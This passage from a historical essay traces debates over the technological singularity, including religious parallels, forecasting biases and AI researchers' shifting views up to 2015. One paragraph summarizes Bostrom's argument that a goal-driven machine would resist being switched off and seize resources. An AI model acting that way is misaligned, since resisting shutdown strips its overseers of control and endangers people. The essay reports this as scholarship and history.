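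Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the reassurance a year later. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil and Lanier. He agreed with them that machines would probably serve people, but he asked which people. He warned that intelligent machines could put many people out of work and give dictators unbeatable armies. If the rich could buy greater intelligence, and greater intelligence made them richer, nobody else could ever catch up. He argued that experts who doubt a robot revolt still have plenty of reason to warn the public.

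Vinge did not change his mind either. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a July 2010 talk at a conference on applications of AI, he kept the dates he had forecast in 1993 (Vinge, 2010).

### Seven reasons and what could have refuted them

The magazine's contributors and the panelists gave seven main reasons for their disbelief, and seldom said what would change their minds. For each reason, the last column of the table gives an observation that should have changed them.

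| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence they offered | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive extrapolation | Zorpette, Nordmann | Chips face physical limits; faster brain–computer links need better knowledge of the brain | The trends continue for decades, or a forecast succeeds that used no trend |
| Ignorance of the brain | Zorpette, Horgan | Nobody knows the neural code | Machines match people at difficult mental work while the brain is still unexplained |
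| Conveniently early date | Zorpette | Believers hope to live long enough to be saved | Forecasters of all ages, and those with no wish to be saved, give similar dates |
| Undefined terms | Some of the AAAI panelists | They called for better definitions | Someone states the claim precisely enough to test |
| The field's slow record | Horvitz and Selman | AI scientists were disappointed by the pace | AI repeatedly advances faster than its own researchers expect |
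| Origin outside the field | Zorpette, Horvitz and Selman | Novels, movies and Kurzweil's book | Leading AI researchers reach the same conclusion |
| Distraction from present problems | Nordmann, Horgan, the AAAI panel | Examples of problems that already need attention | Work on the distant problem also helps with present ones |

Distrust of extrapolation, ignorance of the brain and AI's slow progress are all reasons to doubt the forecasts, but each works best against a particular kind of forecast. Those who distrust extrapolation have good reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, while mind uploading soon is doubtful to anyone who thinks neuroscience has far to go. AI's slow progress is evidence against early dates in general, as it was for Lighthill in 1973. It is much weaker evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, because the slow progress came from research done entirely by people, not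 machines.

Like any charge of wishful thinking, the charge that a date is convenient bears only indirectly on whether the forecast is true. Researchers later checked whether people choose dates that suit their hopes, but Zorpette cited no figures on this.

The complaint about undefined terms was fair, and Bostrom had made it in 1998 when he separated three claims that people were confusing. But it also applies to the skeptics, who can't assure the public that an intelligence explosion won't occur if nobody has clearly said what one is.

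Busy experts have to use reputation to decide what to read, and an idea's reputation depends partly on where it comes from. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings seemed over-hyped and came from outside AI. The claim about their origin was never quite accurate, since Minsky had described rapid self-improvement in 1966, Solomonoff had worked out its arithmetic in 1985, and Moravec had run a robotics laboratory. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Minsky as a speaker at that year's big gathering of enthusiasts, along with Intel's chief technology officer and two invited skeptics, Zorpette and Horgan.

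The charge that the singularity is a distraction depends on the other reasons for disbelief. If superhuman machines are impossible or centuries away, time spent on them is time taken from work on poverty and disease, as Horgan said. If they might arrive within a few decades, societies need to debate them. Nordmann's demand for attention to the "here and now" doesn't settle which is the case. The two sides' priorities also overlapped more than either side noticed. The AAAI panel wanted research on how to verify what a complex system will do, which was useful for medical software and driverless cars and which Wiener had found missing in 1960.

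## 2008 to 2014: whether resemblance to prophecy counts against a forecast

Zorpette, Horvitz and most earlier critics mentioned the Rapture only in passing. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, worked out the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He argued that popular books on robotics and AI contain all three, with science replacing scripture as the authority.

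### Geraci's parallels

Geraci's modern sources are mainly Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, and his ancient ones include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. Jewish authors wrote 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch in the decades after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70 CE, and the narrator of 4 Ezra asks why God lets the destroyers prosper. The answer in such texts is that God will soon defeat evil, found a new kingdom and give the righteous bodies that can live in it forever.

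The table sets out the main parallels from Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, with an ancient example for each.

| Element | Ancient example | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | The righteous suffer while evil powers rule (4 Ezra) | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die; for Moravec the worst part of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
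| A new world | A New Jerusalem comes down from heaven (Revelation) | Minds live in cyberspace, and machines turn the matter of the universe into thought |
| New bodies | The dead rise imperishable, "in the twinkling of an eye" (1 Corinthians) | People move their minds into machines; later, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine" |
| A guarantee | God has planned it | Evolution and the law of accelerating returns make it inevitable |

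Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, find a parallel even in the order of events. They compare Christ's thousand-year reign to the belief that technology will first create a paradise on Earth and only later do away with biological life. Moravec called the first stage, in which robots would do the work, a "comfortable tribalism".

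In his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci put a fourth element, dualism, ahead of the other three. Dualism divides the world into two opposed halves, and it is the weakest of the four matches. The ancient authors divided the world into good and evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body, or machine and flesh. The wrongdoers in 4 Ezra will be judged, but nobody is to blame for the slow neurons and worn-out bodies in *Mind Children*, and no judgment follows. The belief that bodies have defects that research might remove is not specific to apocalyptic thought, since cancer researchers hold it too.

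The fit also varies by author. Geraci notes that the British engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. He also notes that the chess player and AI writer David Levy doesn't say exactly how people will keep up with intelligent machines.

Geraci also thinks that Western engineers hope to upload their minds because they grew up in a culture full of Jewish and Christian ideas about the end times, and he offers Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Popular Japanese books on robots also link them to religion, but without Moravec's wish to escape the body.

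This is suggestive, but it compares only two cultures, and other evidence points the other way. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, finds the same hopes in more distant cultures. The hero of the Babylonian *Epic of Gilgamesh* seeks immortality, and in one Buddhist scripture people living under the next Buddha reach the age of 80,000. If Babylonians and Buddhists also hoped to escape death, Kurzweil could have arrived at the idea without drawing on Revelation.

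Geraci studied how much these hopes mattered to people who build robots. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before he asked. In his survey, promoted on a website for robot hobbyists, 30 percent of the enthusiasts who answered had read at least one of the books. He concluded that Western robotics research does not and cannot depend on the religious promises, which mainly affect publicity, funding and public expectations. The religious origins of these hopes are therefore a poor guide to whether the research will succeed.

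In 2010 Geraci took no position on whether the forecasts were true, writing that they shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible". In 2018 he counted their resemblance to religious prophecy against them. In an essay for CenSAMM, a center for the study of apocalyptic movements, he argued that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies" because no apocalyptic vision had ever come true.

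Geraci then conceded that Moravec and Kurzweil point to measurable progress, which he thought more promising than reporting a vision one had at night. His remaining objections were that charts of past progress leave out surprises, and that resources and money run out. These objections don't depend on any premise about religion, and Nordmann had made much the same case in 2008. Geraci also judged that the future Moravec predicted looked little closer in 2018 than it had in the 1980s. That is still fair for uploading. For machine intelligence, where his example of the state of the art was a Google feature that suggested short replies to emails, the judgment was soon out of date.

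### Where the singularity and the Rapture differ

Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey and found that both tend to set out stages and near dates. Cole-Turner also examined the part people play in each story. In Lindsey's, people barely understand what is happening and decide only whether to accept Jesus before it is too late. Technology mostly makes things worse, by giving sinful people nuclear weapons. In Kurzweil's, people start the change by building the technology, though their part shrinks once machines surpass them.

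The two also differ on when their god appears. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning and brings the world to the end he has chosen for it, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence emerges only late, as a product of the process. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of these differences, because in both stories a superhuman power ultimately brings about most of what happens.

He matches each forecaster with the nearest religious counterpart, with surprising results. Kurzweil's cheerfulness reminds him less of Lindsey than of Rob Bell, an evangelical pastor who teaches that God wants human partners in renewing the earth and that love wins. He says Lindsey's most obvious secular counterpart is Vinge, because Vinge's superhuman minds may or may not be kind. Yet Lindsey and Vinge hold nearly opposite views on whether anyone can describe what comes after. Anyone who uses such a resemblance as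 evidence has to say which similarities count.

The role of human action may be an important difference between forecasts and prophecies. A forecast that depends on what people do can include conditions under which it fails, as Vinge's did. An event guaranteed by God has no such conditions, so if it doesn't happen on the predicted day, believers can conclude only that someone misread the text.

### Millennial habits among believers and critics

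James Hughes, a sociologist, belonged to the movement he was criticizing. He was a leading transhumanist, meaning that he wanted people to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, found the hope of a perfect new world, which he called millennialism, in China and India as well as Europe, and in fascism and revolutionary socialism as well as religion. The essay is a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, and it warns against four habits of thought:

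- *Utopian optimism*, the belief that history is heading for a wonderful outcome. Hughes's example is Kurzweil.
- *Apocalyptic pessimism*, the same belief with a terrible outcome. He assigns this one to Bill Joy.
- *Fatalism*, the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. Kurzweil insisted, for instance, that his trends had continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions.
- *Messianism*, the belief that one person or group has a unique part in saving everyone.

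In his later article, Hughes gave the last label to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, a small organization that hoped to make the first superintelligence friendly. He described this as building "a literal deus ex machina". Good had used the same phrase in 1965, apparently with approval.

Critics of new technology can have the same habits. After Joy's article in Wired, some environmental groups demanded bans on whole fields of research. In 2001 the bioethicist George Annas warned that enhanced humans might enslave or slaughter the rest, a danger he called "genetic genocide". Tom Horn, a retired American minister, taught that Satan would use human enhancement to create hybrids of people and demons. In 2011 a loose alliance of anarchists claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists and nanotechnology laboratories, and named the Singularity Institute among dozens of further targets. Hughes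 expected more such violence.

All of these critics believed the technology would work, and dreaded it. Zorpette and Nordmann thought very little would happen, so Hughes's diagnosis doesn't apply to them. Hughes also had a stake in the dispute. By his own account, libertarians and singularitarians had pushed the transhumanist movement's left wing, to which he belonged, off the board of its main association in 2009, and words like "messianic" were useful in that quarrel.

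Even so, Hughes wrote that a person can recognize the four habits without agreeing that a particular forecast shows them, and that a realistic assessment may justify great hope or great fear. For example, people who expected the end of the world during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had good reason to.

The Y2K problem, also discussed in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, is harder to classify. Programmers in the 1960s had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so old software might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the last days, and survivalists bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One can count this as a failed prophecy or, as many analysts did, credit the repairs. Once the date has passed, a warning that people acted on looks the same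 as a false alarm, so the record of failed warnings probably includes some that were right.

### From resemblance to disbelief

*The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in the religious magazine First Things on the eve of a predicted Second Coming, asks whether the singularity is "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". It lists several parallels: both are supposed to happen at a specific moment, rest on faith in the biblical sense of confidence in things not seen, have a creed, and promise that death will be defeated. The first two parallels are too loose to be useful, because the fall of the Berlin Wall also happened at a specific moment, and every forecast is about things not seen.

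Steven Kaas, a blogger, answered the joke about nerds in a post called *Rapture of the Nerds, Not*, by setting out how the two events differ. Hughes quotes a list of the same kind from Wikipedia, and presumes that a singularitarian wrote it. The list grants that both beliefs look forward to a millennium and to some form of transcendence, and then names ten differences. It holds up unevenly against the books:

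| Claimed difference | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Natural causes, set off by people | True of every forecaster from Good onward |
| Uncertain outcome | True of Good and Vinge; hardly true of Kurzweil |
| Depends on what people do | True of Vinge's hardware trend; Kurzweil thinks that almost nothing could stop his |
| No privilege for insiders | Doubtful; Hughes says that most singularitarians expect to be among the lucky ones |
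| No revenge on unbelievers | True, though Moravec warns that people "who dally too long on slow Earth" may be eaten |
| Belief rests on evidence | This is the point in dispute |

The list's other claimed differences include rationalism and a lack of religious trappings and anthropomorphism. Its main weakness is the last row, on evidence, because the quality of the evidence determines whether the forecast is credible, regardless of the other nine differences.

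Not everyone takes a likeness to religion as a criticism. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the larger transhumanist groups, published a list of parallels between the Millennium and the singularity. According to the list, both are imminent, both will change minds and bodies, both may extend life indefinitely, and human work may help bring both about. The association's members see these parallels as a fulfillment of Mormon teaching. The parallels are nearly the same as those Geraci found, and they are a reason to doubt the singularity only for someone who already thinks the prophecies are false.

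Yudkowsky gave a more general answer in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. He pointed out that if someone were almost always wrong about yes-or-no questions, you could reverse their answers and almost always be right. To be wrong that reliably, the person would first have to work out the right answers. Foolish people don't know nearly that much, so their believing something is hardly evidence against it. Flying-saucer cults, for example, would exist whether or not there were aliens.

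A careful critic can accept all this and still suspect wishful thinking, or point to the record of failed prophecies. Those prophecies form a reference class, a group of past cases used to judge the next one, and none of them has come true.

How much the suspicion of wishful thinking matters depends on two rates: how often true forecasts look prophetic and how often false ones do. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a reader begins by giving forecasts of radical change a 10 percent chance of being true, and that prophetic features turn up in 60 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 such forecasts:

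1. 100 are true, and 60 of those look prophetic.
2. 900 are false, and 810 of those look prophetic.
3. In all, 870 look prophetic, and 60 of them are true. That is 6.9 percent.

Noticing the likeness has lowered the reader's estimate from 10 percent to about 7. It's a real reduction, but a much smaller one than "we all know it's wrong" would suggest. The same sum gives other results with other numbers:

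| Starting estimate | True forecasts that look prophetic | False forecasts that look prophetic | Estimate after noticing the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

Resemblance to prophecy counts heavily against a forecast, as in the third row, only if true forecasts seldom resemble prophecy. That is implausible for the broad features, because any correct forecast of minds far beyond ours would include a great transformation, a before and an after, and powers that sound godlike. For these features, the second row is closer to the truth.

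Other features are much less likely in a true forecast. There is no reason for the right date to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, or for the right argument to come with a refusal to hear objections. Yudkowsky's remark at seventeen about merely mortal quibbles was a bad sign of this kind, as were the rebukes from Vinge's fans that Hanson complained about.

A critic can also make the likeness look more damaging than it is by counting related features as independent evidence. In the first example, each prophetic feature multiplies the odds by two thirds (60 divided by 90). Four independent features would multiply them by about a fifth, lowering the estimate from 10 percent to about 2. The features on the First Things list call for a smaller reduction because they aren't independent. Someone who hopes to live forever, for example, will probably also expect a particular moment of rescue.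 Geraci's own theory is that the elements are inherited together as a package, so after finding the first three we would learn little from finding the fourth.

The record of failed prophecies could have a larger effect. In January 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, argued that belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a success rate of zero. Under a common rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a success after *n* failures and no successes is 1 in *n* + 2. After 98 failed prophecies, the next one would have a 1 percent chance of coming true.

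That figure applies only if the singularity belongs in the class. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Good's argument belongs with the prophecies, at 1 percent, or with ambitious technology forecasts, which we might put at 30 percent. The combined estimate is then 15.5 percent, almost all of it from the second possibility, so the result depends mainly on the reader's choice of class. Yudkowsky objected soon afterward that such counting is reliable when the next case closely resembles the earlier ones, as when students estimate how long their essays will take. He added that people who disagree about the singularity choose different classes. Hanson's class contained two successes, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry.

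The record of zero successes is also less informative than it looks. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to count it, so the record for such forecasts can contain only failures, however great the danger is. And some prophetic stories have been partly right. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the great cities, and the survivors found a world government and enter an age of plenty. The plot follows the pattern of an apocalypse, in which a kingdom follows the tribulation. Real atomic bombs arrived thirty-one years later, but the world government and the age of plenty did not follow. A reader of Kurzweil could likewise take his forecasts about machines seriously without accepting his forecast of immortality.

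### Testing the convenient date

The convenient date, which Zorpette had treated as the most damaging prophetic feature, is the easiest to check. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had done so in the early 1990s, before his article. She collected public predictions that people would soon upload their minds and found that the predicted dates closely matched the years in which the men who made the predictions would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau told the story in *Radical Evolution* (2005), and in 2007 Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes–Garreau law" to the idea that people expect a hoped-for technology just in time to benefit from it themselves.

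The best-known forecasters seem to fit the law. Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, turned 84 in 2000. Moravec will turn 80 in 2028, the approximate date in his first book, and Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029. Vinge would have turned 86 in 2030, the last year of his predicted range. Von Foerster is an exception, since he would have turned 115 on the doomsday date he predicted. But Good promised his readers no rescue, so if the law explains his date, it isn't because he hoped to be saved. These four matches also don't test the law, because one can always find a few famous forecasters who fit.

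Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the institute and collected 257 AI predictions made from 1950 onward. Armstrong and Sotala kept the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. This took some judgment, since "by 2050" may mean 2050 or any time before it.

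They then compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law were true, the dates should have clustered just before the forecasters' likely deaths, but they didn't.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead of the time of writing. A date in that range is near enough to interest readers but far enough away that few people will hold the forecaster to it. This pattern may also explain what Maes saw. A fifty-year-old researcher who says "about twenty years" has named a date within his expected lifetime, whether or not he hopes to be saved.

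Comparing forecasters of different ages can separate the two explanations. Under the Maes–Garreau law, a person of seventy should expect the technology much sooner than a person of thirty, because he has less time left. If people just say "twenty years", age should make no difference. AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, later corrected the dataset and ran this comparison. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years to human-level AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. Under the law, it would be strongly negative. The project concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for predictions of human-level AI.

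Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was based on misread data. People often cited it to show that AI researchers knew nothing special about the timing. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model, a philosophical argument or some other method, and someone had misread it as a record of who was an expert. An expert who used a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. In the corrected data, people working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

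The sample has two limits that no correction can remove. It consists of public statements, and someone who expects human-level AI in twenty years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in two hundred. This alone could produce some of the bunching at 15 to 25 years. The sample also includes only a handful of predictions from before 1980, too few to show reliably how forecasting habits changed.

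The forecasts in the dataset are also about human-level AI, whereas Maes had looked at uploading, and a person can expect human-level AI without hoping to gain anything from it. The near-zero correlation is evidence against the idea that AI forecasters in general choose dates so that AI will arrive before they die. It doesn't rule this out for the smaller group who openly hoped to be saved. Kurzweil's dietary advice makes him the obvious candidate, but a sample of 95 mixed predictions can't show whether one person chose his dates this way.

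## 2010 to 2022: how the forecasts gained academic and public standing

Some months after the AAAI panelists met at Asilomar, David Chalmers, already well known among philosophers for his work on consciousness, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York, the enthusiasts' annual gathering. He turned the talk into the 2010 paper that rebuilt Good's argument. In it he complained that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suspected that its "highly speculative flavour" had put them off, and he called their resistance "a shame". Within five years the leaders of AI research were signing a public letter on the subject, influenced more by events in their own laboratories than by Chalmers.

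### Chalmers and his commentators

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected his conclusion to say which premise was false, so he gave each premise its own support:

1. *Machines will equal people.* The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Evolution also produced intelligence without any foresight, which suggests that engineers can do it too.
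2. *Machines will then surpass people.* Engineers will probably build the first such machine by a method that they can extend, such as programming or machine learning, and extending it will give them a better machine.
3. *Machines will then surpass people by far.* A more intelligent machine can design machines that are more intelligent in proportion. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

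Chalmers predicted a singularity "absent defeaters", and he counted as defeaters only things that stop intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war. He saw that if anything that prevents a singularity counted, his prediction would be true by definition. Under his narrower definition, the argument is wrong if better machines simply become too hard to design.

He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. He distrusted extrapolations of computer speed because he thought AI mainly lacked the right algorithms, which "no-one has come close to finding".

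Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed, at a party during a 2010 conference in Tucson, that the talk would make a good subject for a symposium. The Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 commentaries, including nine by philosophers and eight by AI researchers. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about fifteen authors who endorsed a singularity or leaned that way, three mild skeptics and seven firm ones. The count is poor evidence of what academics in general believed, because Awret had invited many of the contributors, including Kurzweil. A more informative finding is that four of the seven firm skeptics never really engaged with the premises.

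Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores had been rising by about three points per decade, and economies and cultures were growing too. He thought these trends alone would eventually make our descendants as superior to us as we are to mice. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which would produce a brilliant population but a far smaller gap than the one between a person and a mouse.

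Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disputed the third premise, arguing that the gains can add up to very little if each machine improves on its designer by less than the previous machine did. The same happens when *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, is below 1. Chalmers replied that he had defined his sequence so that every step is at least a certain minimum size. That answers the formal objection, but someone still has to show that such a sequence exists. Chalmers accepted this, writing that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentators had concentrated on it.

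The best challenge to the intelligence explosion thesis came from a teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley. If a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher, and teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, then a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. Chalmers thought designing machines might be different, but he recommended working through this parody of the argument as an exercise.

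Two commentators revived the objection that the singularity distracts from more serious problems. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more pressing, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there was even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, about a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions to think about the environment.

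Another philosopher, Eric Steinhart, traced the idea's links to theology. Chalmers found the links fascinating but pointed out that very few of the theological works contain an intelligence explosion, in which each mind designs a better one. So the great transformation at the end of the forecast has the clearest religious ancestry, while Good's mechanism has little.

The symposium made it respectable for philosophers to write about the subject, but there is little sign that it changed many minds among people who built AI systems.

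### Why AI researchers changed their minds

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, spoke at a conference in San Juan on 4 January 2015, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the other speakers as Bostrom, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In his slides, Selman reported that sentiment had shifted among "a good fraction" of AI researchers since 2009 because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. This was his impression, not a poll result, but he had helped write the earlier reassurance and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the change.

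His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed programs that could plan and reason, assuming someone would supply a description of the scene. Even the driverless car that won the desert race in 2005 had, in Selman's word, driven "blind". Once programs could recognize objects and speech, engineers could connect them to decades of work on planning.

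The best-known result of this kind came in 2012, in an annual contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program made five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that missed the right answer 15 percent of the time, while the next best entry missed it 26 percent. By the end of 2015, the winning program's error rate was under 4 percent, lower than a trained person had managed on the same test.

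Selman's second reason was that this success supported what he called Moravec's hardware hypothesis. The core ideas behind the networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted the advance. He and Horvitz had cited the field's disappointing pace in 2009, so unexpectedly fast progress was a good reason to reconsider. The advance also counts against Chalmers's remark about algorithms, because by 2010 researchers had already found an important part of what they needed, but computers were too slow for them to show it.

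His third reason was that Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were investing money at a scale "never seen before in our field". Omohundro's *AI, Robotics, and Smart Contracts* lists deals from 2012 and 2013, including Amazon's $775 million purchase of the warehouse-robot maker Kiva and Google's purchase of DNNresearch, the company Hinton had formed with his two students. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders openly aimed at general intelligence, for about $500 million.

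Money mattered more than Moravec had expected. In 2020 the research company OpenAI released GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. Training it took several hundred thousand times as much computation as the Toronto network had taken eight years earlier. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, as Moravec assumed, the same budget would have bought only 16 times as much. Specialized chips made up part of the difference, and companies made up the rest by spending far more.

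Selman also told his audience that programs still lacked common sense, and gave this example: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that "it" means the table, but a program needs some common sense to work that out. In a 2016 competition on puzzles of this type, the best program got 58 percent right, not far above guessing. In 2020, GPT-3 got nearly 90 percent of a standard set right without any special training for them. Skeptics reasonably suspected that it was exploiting associations between words, but few had expected it to do so well by any method.

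Progress in Go was similarly surprising. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were gaining about one rank per year, and that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. Nordmann had warned against extrapolating from past progress because it might slow down, but Bostrom's extrapolation underestimated how quickly Go programs would improve.

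In late 2020 another DeepMind program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a browser could use. These results undermined the argument from slow progress, which critics had used since Lighthill. They did not test Good's argument directly, because people had designed all of these systems.

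### Bostrom drops the word

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. By 2014 he directed an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival, and he had become more careful about dates and words. Bostrom (2014) says on the first page of *Superintelligence* that the book is not about "the singularity". He prefers "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" because "singularity" has been used in too many senses and has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He describes Hanson's pattern of ever faster economic eras but puts little weight on it, and his case doesn't rest on growth curves.

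Bostrom conceded the critics' point about convenient dates. He wrote that since the 1940s forecasters had kept placing intelligent machines about twenty years away, so the predicted date had receded by a year every year. He added that twenty years may be about as long as a forecaster's career has left. He thought that AI researchers themselves put too little probability on late dates.

Most of the book concerns what a superintelligent machine would do. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips would therefore resist being switched off, and would eventually use everything people need to live. Wiener had also worried about badly chosen purposes, and Bostrom adds an argument for why the damage would not stay small. Like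 Good's argument, Bostrom's does not promise that anyone will be saved from death.

Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity", but it soon returned in coverage of his work. The magazine Pacific Standard headed its review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* noted that Bostrom had spent two decades among transhumanists who expected "a moment of epochal transformation". Pacific Standard's reviewer objected that for every future in which Bostrom's advice saves us, we can imagine another in which it kills us, perhaps because a machine resents the precautions. That would be a good objection if the two futures were equally likely, but the reviewer gave no reason to think they are, and the same reasoning would rule out ordinary precautions such as fire drills.

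Scholars took the book more seriously. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed it in the journal Futures under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Ten years after the book came out, Quillette (2024) credited it more than any other book with moving worries about AI from "silly" to "serious".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably deserves only part of the credit for the change in opinion. Yudkowsky had been making many of the same arguments for more than a decade but had persuaded few AI researchers, and Selman's slides list no book or argument among the causes of the change. Bostrom had an Oxford post, a university press and a sober tone, and his book appeared two years after the Toronto result, when recent progress in AI had surprised researchers. The book let them discuss the future of AI without seeming to join Kurzweil's movement.

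That mattered to people who remembered the missed deadlines of the 1960s. Bostrom quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who complained that concern for "respectability" had made his younger colleagues timid. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, and prefaced this with "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the Slate Star Codex post that quotes Davison, also includes a statement from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately worried.

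### From a dated event to a risk worth research

In May 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek took the subject to newspaper readers in *The Independent*. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by a film in which Johnny Depp's character uploads his mind. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that Good had shown how such machines might improve themselves repeatedly.

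They then imagined that a superior alien civilization had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we would not reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI in about that way. Because the aliens have announced that they are coming, the comparison assumes that superhuman AI is coming too, which a skeptic would deny. The appeal to physics shows only that superhuman machines are possible. But they were right to complain that almost nobody outside a few nonprofit institutes was studying the question. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main institutes each had a budget of about $1 million a year in August 2015.

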